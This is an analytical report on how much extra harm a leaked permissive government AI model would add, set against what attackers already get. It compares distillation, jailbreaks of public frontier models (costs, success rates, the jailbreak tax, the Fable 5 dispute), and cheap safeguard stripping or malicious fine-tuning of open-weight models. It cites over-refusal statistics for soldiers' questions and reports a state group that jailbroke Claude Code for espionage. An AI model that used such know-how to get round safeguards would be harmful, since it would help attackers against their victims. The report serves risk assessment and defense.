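Distillation copies a model's behavior without its weights. Someone sends the original model many prompts, saves the answers, and trains another model, usually called the student, to produce similar ones. The student can be much smaller than the original, which makes it much cheaper to run, but it tends to learn best what the saved answers cover.

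Developers already treat illicit distillation as misuse. *AI in the Crosshairs* (Maier, 2026) describes Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, which covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes illicit distillation among seven areas of harm. The threat report concerns the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so it is not evidence that anyone has distilled Claude Gov. It is also uncertain how much distillation helps. Lambert thought it helped open-weight models keep pace on important benchmarks, but not necessarily by much.

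A permissive model would give a distiller full answers to requests that the public version refuses. A student model trained on those answers would learn to give them too. The server's classifiers and monitoring would not carry over to the student, and the distiller could delete any remaining refusals from the data before training.

The distiller would probably start from an open-weight model and could strip its safeguards without the government variant. The added harm in the formula therefore depends on how much the stolen answers improve that model's performance. If the answers mostly teach it to comply with requests, the gain may be close to zero. If they show how a much stronger model solves hard problems step by step, the gain could be substantial, though developers often hide a model's full reasoning from users, which leaves less to copy.

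A thief with one stolen account would have to use it heavily to collect enough answers to train a student model, which gives the owner a chance to notice. But if an agency keeps records of its staff's prompts and the model's answers, a thief could steal those records and train the student without querying the original model at all. The student would keep working even if the agency then closed every account.

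## What attackers get by jailbreaking public frontier models

An attacker without a leaked model can still try to jailbreak a public one. In 2026, experts can often find some jailbreak for even the best-defended models within hours or days, but it may unlock anything from a single harmless answer to almost everything the model can do. To estimate B, the success rate with the best alternative, an analyst has to know what the jailbreak unlocks, how long it will work, and how much it degrades the answers.

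### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Developers set their classifiers to block some probably innocent requests as a safety margin. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets answers to requests within that margin, which are unlikely to help an attacker. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them, such as most offensive hacking tasks.

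There is no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal". FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, uses the word for a jailbreak that succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A jailbreak can meet that test and still fail in every other domain.

Some jailbreaks get answers to single questions but fail when the model has to run commands and use tools over many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each turn would get worse results at a much higher cost. OpenAI therefore concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks. The argument is weaker for an attacker who is missing only one piece of information.

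### The time and money needed to find one

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has found vulnerabilities in every system it has examined, but safeguards have improved. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart and found that the newer one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the institute, said the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, apparently in the same comparison.

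That trend has not continued in the institute's later tests. The Decoder reported that in April 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before the July release, often within hours, and some worked on long tasks.

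Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, held up somewhat better. According to the institute's interim findings, included in Anthropic's system card for the model, its testers had a jailbreak within a few hours that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a complete one. The institute warned against using these times to compare models, because it had to adapt its methods and had little time.

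Few criminals could match these results. The institute's staff are specialists, and for GPT-5.6 OpenAI showed them the exact wording of its policy, its monitoring system's reasoning, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. A public contest gives a better idea of what attackers without such access can do. Anthropic and the security firm Gray Swan offered rewards for jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards much like those on Fable 5. Participants made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found no universal jailbreak and only two task-specific ones, both for simpler tasks. But the rules barred them from running highly automated attacks or returning to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker could try.

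Using an attacker model and no human expert, Franco (2026) got harmful answers to as many as 6.1% of requests to Fable 5 and 11.5% of requests to Opus 4.8. Franco concluded that even the best-tested models remain breakable under sustained pressure. That is fair for individual answers, but a method that fails more than 90% of the time on Fable 5 is a poor basis for an attack with a hundred steps.

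Other public models are far easier to jailbreak. In July, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI gave four companies' leading models the same test (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from known components and another 500 with expert guidance, then estimated what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 guided by experts | Estimated cost to find one |
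|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

Each jailbreak in the table was universal in at least one of five domains, but not necessarily in all five. For example, the team found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. In the cyber domain alone, the estimated cost for Grok was $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

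The result for GPT-5.6 Sol probably differs from the UK institute's success against GPT-5.6 because FAR.AI deliberately left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's behavior, which are among the most powerful. FAR.AI's dollar figures measure the cost of searching with its own toolkit, not what a criminal would pay on a market.

FAR.AI argues that the security of the whole system depends on the least protected model within reach, because an attacker who fails with one model can move on to another. But a poorly protected model matters for the baseline only if it is capable enough for the attack. A petty criminal's best alternative to the leaked model may be a jailbroken Grok, while a skilled state team might spend weeks jailbreaking a more capable model.

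### How long a jailbreak lasts

Developers can often block a jailbreak quickly once they learn of it. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of AI chip time to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best one it found succeeded on 10% of tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with the safeguards running. After OpenAI changed the safeguards, its success rate fell to 0%.

That figure covers one jailbreak. OpenAI also worked to block the jailbreaks the UK institute had reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. The Decoder reported that a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying how well OpenAI's final fixes for GPT-5.5 worked.

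Some jailbreaks also work on newer models than the ones they were written for. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The bug-bounty firm 0DIN says eleven jailbreaks already in its catalog worked on Fable 5 within hours of release. The firm has a commercial interest in the problem, and such counts depend on what qualifies as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic rejected a hacker's separate jailbreak claim from the same week.

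A jailbreak tends to stop working sooner if it is published. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly because companies patch them, so they adapted the underlying ideas instead. None of these tests shows how long a jailbreak keeps working if its finder keeps it secret and uses it sparingly. A careful intelligence service might be able to use one for months, but a gang that sells its method to hundreds of customers probably could not.

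### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can get an answer and still make it worse. It may add long instructions or disguise the question, which gives the model more to work through. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the jailbreak tax. They usually measure it as the percentage drop from the model's normal score:

tax = (normal score − jailbroken score) / normal score

The jailbreak tax, the capability a model loses when jailbroken, is a weaker reason than it used to be to expect little from jailbroken models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on multiple-choice biology questions under 28 jailbreaks. The researchers tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. The small model Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score. Opus 4.6, set to think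 as long as possible, lost an average of 7.7%, and only about 2% with the strongest jailbreak.

The average is a little misleading, because most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. The strongest one got past them on 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology questions, depending on the model. The attackers most likely to get through may therefore also lose the least model performance by jailbreaking.

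The tax was larger on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test of tasks with several steps, the average tax was 40% for a subset of the jailbreaks. But it was under 1% on OpenAI's cybersecurity benchmark, which also involves long tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 83.6% of those tasks normally and 83.0% with OpenAI's best jailbreak when nothing was blocking it. The two tests used different jailbreaks, models and tasks, so a single figure for long tasks would be a guess.

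In the invented example from earlier, the leaked model succeeds in 12% of 1,000 attempts, and each success does $100,000 of damage, for a total of $12 million. If the attackers' best alternative is an equally capable public model with a jailbreak that always works, the leak adds $12 million multiplied by the tax, which is $240,000 at 2%, $924,000 at 7.7% and $4.8 million at 40%. This assumes that a drop in test scores reduces successful attacks by the same proportion, which nobody has shown.

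### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for cyber defense. The pair resembles a public model and its permissive government variant.

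A leaked permissive model could offer an attacker much more than a public one. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 without safeguards wrote a full working exploit for flaws in the Firefox browser in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, the company's previous public model. The test left out some of the browser's usual protections. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, so an attacker who can't jailbreak Fable 5 would be much less likely to get a working exploit on this task than one with a leaked Mythos 5.

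Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

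Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

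#### What Anthropic found

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The company concluded that the technique exposed no abilities specific to Mythos and involved only routine defensive work.

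Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and largely agreed. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had tested known flaws and code with deliberately planted flaws, and had reported no new vulnerabilities in real software. She called the government's response "regulatory overreaction" and argued that nobody could block this use without making models worse at finding bugs for defenders. Moussouris has advised the government on export controls, but she got the report from Anthropic, so her view is not fully independent of the company's.

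#### What officials argued

According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the administration described the jailbreak as coming from a "highly credible trusted partner". An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the order would never have happened if the company had paused access or fixed the problem instead of dismissing it as isolated.

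The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic compared the help Amazon got with the help available elsewhere, as the marginal-harm formula requires. On the evidence it published, the difference was zero. Officials seem to have been more worried about the model behind the safeguards, since a bypass found within days might lead to a more effective one. Their concern was reasonable because the UK institute's testers had already got partway through long malicious tasks, although Amazon's finding did not show that anyone could reach the full abilities of Mythos 5.

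CNAS wrote on 26 June that the severity of the jailbreak was still contested, and recommended a standing government process for reproducing and assessing jailbreak reports. Paubox reported that Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, later said the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

#### The return on 1 July

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of U.S. organizations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

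By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Jailbreaking Fable 5 gives an attacker less than having Mythos 5 would. Amazon's technique gave its users about as much help as a much weaker model would have. An analyst who assumed that any jailbreak makes a public model as useful as its permissive variant would set B far too high and underestimate the added harm of a leak.

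### The four severity criteria, applied to a leak

During the dispute, companies and officials had no common scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned, assessors score a cyber jailbreak on four criteria and combine the scores into a level from 0 to 4. Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below it. The same criteria give a rough way to compare a leaked permissive model with a jailbreak:

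| Criterion | What raises the score | Leaked weights of a permissive model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow | High only if the model clearly beats the attacker's other tools |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | High once the thief removes any remaining refusals |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | High, because the model needs no special prompting |
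| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique | Highest if the thief posts the weights, close to zero if a spy agency hides them |

Capability gain matters most in the draft. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy to use it is. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same rule, a leaked model no better than what attackers already have would also score zero.

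The draft lets assessors raise a score, but not lower it, for reasons the four criteria miss, such as the lack of a near-term fix. That reason fits stolen weights well. Anthropic could train a classifier against Amazon's technique in about two weeks, but a developer cannot add one to a copy on someone else's computers.

For this use, the draft lacks an explicit measure of hardware cost, though it does count the effort and skill an attacker needs. It also does not estimate the number of attacks, so a high level is not an estimate of harm. CNAS proposes slightly different criteria: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, how many people can get it, and whether the jailbreak works on long tasks as well as single questions. The last criterion is useful here because jailbreaks of well-defended models have been least reliable on long tasks.

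### What a jailbreak user lacks

#### Reliability and breadth

Safeguards that block only a small share of steps can still interrupt a long attack. If an attack takes 100 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of being blocked, the attacker gets through without a block only 37% of the time. With a 5% chance per step, that falls to 0.6%. Real attackers can rephrase a request and try again, so they would do better, but every retry takes time and gives the developer another chance to notice. Once a thief has removed the refusals from stolen weights, blocks no longer interrupt the work, although the model can still make mistakes.

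Someone with stolen weights also does not need a separate jailbreak for each subject. A jailbreak for hacking questions may not work for chemistry questions, and FAR.AI's random search mostly found jailbreaks that worked in only one domain. A permissive government model might have the same limitation if its developer loosened it in only one area, until the thief retrained it.

#### Privacy and freedom from bans

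A company that hosts a model can look for misuse after it happens. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, partly to study jailbreaks. OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly try to get dangerous help, even if each request looks ambiguous on its own.

The best-known example of attackers jailbreaking a public frontier model is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company detected it in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group got around Claude's refusals and used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people intervening at only a few decision points. The attackers broke into a small number of the targets.

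The campaign is good evidence that jailbroken hosted models belong in the baseline, even when the attacker is a state. A well-resourced group chose to use one despite the risk of exposure, with some success, though Claude sometimes overstated its findings or made up login details that did not work.

But hosting also let Anthropic end the campaign. In the ten days after noticing the activity, Anthropic worked out the campaign's extent, banned the accounts, notified affected organizations and contacted the authorities. If the group had run stolen weights on its own computers, Anthropic would have had no prompts to find. The victims might still have detected the intrusions, but they would have had no warning from the developer. In the formula, this kind of detection lowers the baseline number of attempts and probably the damage per success. An analyst who compares only success rates will miss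 both effects.

One case cannot show how often such detection works. Anthropic could report only a campaign it had noticed, and better-hidden ones may have continued. The account also comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its monitoring is effective.

### Public models keep improving

An attacker who jailbreaks public models has an advantage over one who steals a model, because the developer keeps releasing better models while the stolen copy stays the same unless the thief improves it. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another test, ExploitGym, the score rose from 30.3% to 42.4%. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the successors to its June models, meet or exceed Mythos 5 on its cybersecurity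 tests, so a copy of Mythos 5 stolen in June would now be outdated.

But safeguards also improve. In its account of Astra's development, OpenAI says the model refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers cannot fully use a stronger public model until they find a jailbreak that works on it. A leaked model's exposure window may therefore stay open for some time after a better public model comes out, and it could reopen if the public model's developer blocks the jailbreak that closed it.

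## What attackers get by stripping safeguards from open-weight models

When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own or rented hardware, the only safeguard is the model's refusal training. Anyone with the weights can weaken that training while leaving most of the model's other abilities intact. To include stripped models in the baseline, an analyst needs to know how much removing the safeguard costs and how much worse it makes the model.

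### The price of safeguard removal

Removing safeguards took little money or time even with early models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of modified open-weight models, cites a team that spent under $200 in 2024 to strip most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model. Another team needed about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Meta's Llama 2 answer nearly every unsafe request it had previously refused.

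Removing safeguards now also takes little skill. In May 2026 the Financial Times used a free tool to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, without specialist hardware. The story, reprinted in the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, also describes tests with the AI safety group Alice in which stripped models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removal used to require someone better informed and more persistent.

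The largest models cost more to strip. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese lab Z.ai launched in August 2026, needs data-center hardware. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed the model's safeguards using about 2,200 hours of AI chip time, worth roughly $4,400. The model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests before and between 2% and 12% afterwards. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would spend about $1,200. Running a model the size of Mythos costs several times that every day, by Lambert's rough figures.

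Most attackers would not have to pay even the $1,200, because other people put stripped copies of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release. Some might not need a stripped copy at all. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The 100% came from the stripped version, and the other techniques did not change the weights. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so the comparison suits their employer, as Vonk points out. But strangers published stripped copies quickly, which supports the main finding.

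### The EdgeRunner study of military refusals

EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models, measured in March 2026 how often models refuse soldiers' questions and what the models lose when those refusals are removed (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*). U.S. Army veterans wrote 221 questions without help from AI, and the main author had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The questions had to be realistic and common in military work, but also likely to trigger a refusal.

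The researchers tested 31 public models and 3 military ones. Software searched the replies for phrases typical of refusals. When it found one, another AI model classified the reply as a refusal, a vague deflection, or an honest admission that the tested model lacked the information.

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, at 98.2%. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 45.1%. One version of Grok answered 58.1% when it replied immediately but only 16.6% when it reasoned first. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, answered 66.7%, the most of any public model.

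These rates overstate how often models would refuse soldiers, since the veterans chose questions that models tend to decline. The ranking is also out of date, because developers have released successors to all the leading models in the study.

Many of the refusals that a military customer wants to remove concern legitimate questions. Soldiers, for instance, have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that a military model should lose only the refusals that get in the way of a mission. A leaked government model could therefore refuse far less than the public version without giving a criminal much that is new.

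Attackers could also get many of the same answers elsewhere. DeepSeek R1 answered two thirds of the veterans' questions without a jailbreak or any change to its weights. The researchers counted answers without checking whether they were correct, so a government model's answers might still be better.

#### What removal cost in ability

EdgeRunner 20B, one of the three military models, was built from OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b and had kept nearly all of its refusals, answering 3.0% of the questions. The team removed its refusals to different degrees and retested each version on military subjects and on general tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. The losses below are percentages of the original model's scores.

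| Version of EdgeRunner 20B | Veterans' questions answered | Average loss on military tasks | Loss on the military cyber test | Average loss on general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0% | None | None | None |
| Moderately stripped | 69.5% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Heavily stripped | 88.2% | 7.1% | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| Highest answer rate | 93.1% | 14.3% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Most heavily stripped | 82.7% | 34.2% | 16.3% | 10.3% |

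Editing the model to give the first two thirds of the answers did little damage, but getting the rest did steadily more. Past a certain point, further editing damaged the model so much that it answered fewer questions and got more of them wrong. The researchers found no clear pattern in the new mistakes. The model reasoned at the same length as before but reached wrong conclusions more often.

The averages combine very different results across subjects. For the version with the highest answer rate, scores fell by 24.0% on a test about the C-130 transport plane and by 4.0% on the cyber test. A criminal would care more about the cyber result. But that test consists of questions and answers, and a model can do well on it without being able to carry out an attack.

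### Whether larger models lose less

Small models can lose a lot of their ability when their safeguards are stripped. FitzGerald and colleagues also tested a stripped copy of Google's Gemma 3 12B that someone had published online. It answered 95.5% of the veterans' questions, but its scores fell by an average of 12.3% on general tasks and by 27.8% on very difficult science questions.

Anthropic, by contrast, found no drop on science questions after it stripped the safeguards from GLM-5.3. That model is far larger than Gemma 3 12B or EdgeRunner 20B, and larger models may lose less ability when stripped. The jailbreak tax was also much higher for the small Haiku 4.5 than for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's researchers may also have removed the safeguards more carefully. One large model and one kind of test are weak evidence either way.

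Results on single questions may also understate how much removing safeguards hurts a model's performance on long attacks. A model with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each of 100 steps finishes 37% of the time. If removal raises that chance to 1.2%, the model finishes 30% of the time, almost a fifth less often, although the change would barely show in a test of individual steps. None of these studies compared a model's performance on long cyberattacks before and after removal.

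For the baseline, it seems reasonable to assume a loss of 0% to 5% when a competent team strips the safeguards from a large open-weight model. When a hobbyist strips a small model as completely as possible, 10% to 15% is a safer assumption.

### How common stripped models are

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool that the Financial Times used, told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 stripped models since its release in 2025. Users had downloaded those models 13 million times. Weidmann also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that removal is "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

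*Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the most systematic count, is about a year old and covers 8,608 Hugging Face repositories (model pages) whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had altered the model's safety training. The study tested a selection of the models on requests for election disinformation, help with crimes and ways around regulations. Unmodified models complied with 18.8% of the unsafe requests, and modified ones with an average of 74.1%. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as others five times their size. More than half of the repositories used a file format designed for consumer hardware.

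These totals show that a novice can find a stripped model without knowing how to make one, so even a novice's baseline should include a stripped model that fits their hardware. The totals don't show how many attackers there are. Hugging Face counts another download when the same person sets up a new machine, and it doesn't publish how many people downloaded the models. The study's search terms included "roleplay", so some of the models were probably for fiction. Many are too small to be much use in a serious attack.

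The same study found that 5% of the accounts publishing these models received over 60% of the downloads. Hugging Face could make casual access harder by removing the most popular models, but other people could replace them using a tool that works in minutes.

#### A commercial product built on GLM-5.3

Most people lack the hardware to run the largest stripped models, but they may be able to pay someone else to run them. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that a startup in Palo Alto launched a product in September 2026 based on GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed. The company advertises it for offensive cyber work that other models refuse, and says the original model's reasoning and coding abilities "carry over unchanged". That claim fits Anthropic's result on science questions, but the company has a commercial interest in making it.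 The product still refuses to write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

No federal policy requires a company to build particular safeguards into such a product, and the administration's voluntary testing framework exempts open-source models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "alarming" that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without regulation.

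The product raises the baseline most for attackers who have money but no technical staff. It is less attractive to anyone who needs secrecy, because a customer of an American company usually leaves a payment record and has to trust the company with their prompts. Running stolen weights on private hardware would avoid these problems, but so would running a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3.

### Models that hardly refuse to begin with

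Attackers don't need to strip safeguards from some capable open-weight models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

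The UK AI Security Institute similarly wrote in July 2026 that safeguards had largely failed to impede its tests of recent open-weight models, though DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused.

Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 refused over 90% of harmful requests with its safeguards intact. This may differ from SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 because Z.ai strengthened the newer model, having announced extra safety work before publishing the weights. The requests also differed, since Anthropic's were clearly harmful, while a benchmark task can look like a technical exercise. GLM-5.2 might still refuse someone who said they were planning a crime.

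When an open-weight model already does the work an attacker wants, the attacker doesn't need to remove its safeguards, so the model loses no ability. A leaked government variant's low refusal rate then gives that attacker no advantage, and the variant can add harm only if it is better at the task.

Defenders benefit from these models too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a commercial frontier model refused to help the company, so it turned to GLM-5.2, as the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) indicates. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Whoever is right, defenders have GLM-5.2 whether or not a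 government model leaks, so an estimate of the harm a leak would add should count this benefit both with and without the leak.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss study and what followed

Besides stopping a model's refusals, someone with the weights can train it to be better at harmful tasks. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI tried this by training them to be as capable as it could make them in biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls this procedure malicious fine-tuning.

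The modified gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models of the time, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what an attacker could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

The study was a marginal-risk analysis with a sensible baseline, and its conclusion was reasonable in 2025, but it is now out of date. Thirteen months later, CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" and put it about four months behind the best American models on cyber tasks. Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete software exploits without human guidance. An analyst who still used gpt-oss as the best open-weight alternative would set B much too low and overestimate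 the harm of a leak.

OpenAI's procedure is more relevant now than its result. A state with its own AI researchers would train a stripped model further if that could improve it. The baseline for what such a state can already do should therefore include an open-weight model that skilled people have trained for the task. Tests of stripped models alone will underestimate that baseline. Z.ai has published no comparable worst-case test for GLM-5.2, or even a safety framework, so outsiders have to run such tests themselves.

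### How well the defenses hold up

#### Training models to resist tampering

Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) reported that attackers could undo the existing methods within minutes. The prospects had improved little by March 2026. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so these methods can at most make removing them laborious.

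Even that goal is hard to achieve for a model anyone can download. If better safeguards raised the cost of stripping GLM-5.3 from $1,200 to $120,000, few criminals would pay. But if one person paid and published the stripped model, everyone else could get it for free.

#### Filtering the training data

A more promising defense is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker who then strips the model's refusals gains little dangerous knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering can be more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defenses that developers add after training. The filtered model lost little general performance.

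In their review of the research, Casper and colleagues concluded that filtering training data works for whole scientific domains but not for simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. Results also depend on how the filtering is done. OpenAI's researchers found that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Another approach used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model but threw out many harmless documents. Ethayarajh argued in the Financial Times that a model with no knowledge of dangerous subjects might fail to recognize when someone is using it for harm.

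Hacking is the hardest case for filtering because the skills for attacking software overlap heavily with those for defending it. Whether filtering can separate them is an open question, and developers also have commercial reasons not to try. Z.ai, for example, deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

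A leak could matter more if the developers of open-weight models filter dangerous biology out of their training data, because this lowers the attacker's baseline in biology. A stolen frontier model whose developer kept that knowledge and relied on classifiers to restrict access to it would then offer more help with biology than anything else available. If its developer had also filtered the data, the stolen copy would lack the same knowledge unless the government's own training had added it. An analyst should therefore estimate B separately for biology and for hacking.

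#### Staged release

Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. Axios reported the plan on the day of the launch. The delay gave those partners time to look for flaws before attackers had the model. Strengthening the safeguards helped less, since modified copies appeared within days of the release.

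Developers can also publish a classifier alongside an open-weight model to help honest companies that build products with it, but an attacker can leave the classifier off.

### Whether a developer-built variant beats a stripped one

FitzGerald and colleagues argue that stripping safeguards is only a stopgap for the military. They write that raising answer rates to the high 90s reduces performance on core tasks by 10% to 30%, and that the only way to avoid this loss is to train a model without refusal data from the start. If so, a thief who stole a purpose-built government model would get high answer rates without the performance loss that comes with stripping.

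The argument is plausible, but the team did not build such a model, and EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in purpose-built military AI. Another of the company's military models, based on one from the French developer Mistral, is an easier option because it answered 63.7% of the veterans' questions in the study without any stripping.

A developer can also make a model more permissive without altering its weights or reducing its ability, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The EdgeRunner results suggest that this can matter for military users, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a blank reply to 12.8% of the questions, probably because of filters outside the model. But this kind of loosening doesn't help someone who steals the weights, because they would run the model without the developer's server anyway.

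How much a thief gains by taking the government variant depends on what else the thief could have taken. If the thief could have copied the public version instead, taking the government variant saves a few thousand dollars of work and avoids whatever loss of ability would come from stripping the public version's safeguards.

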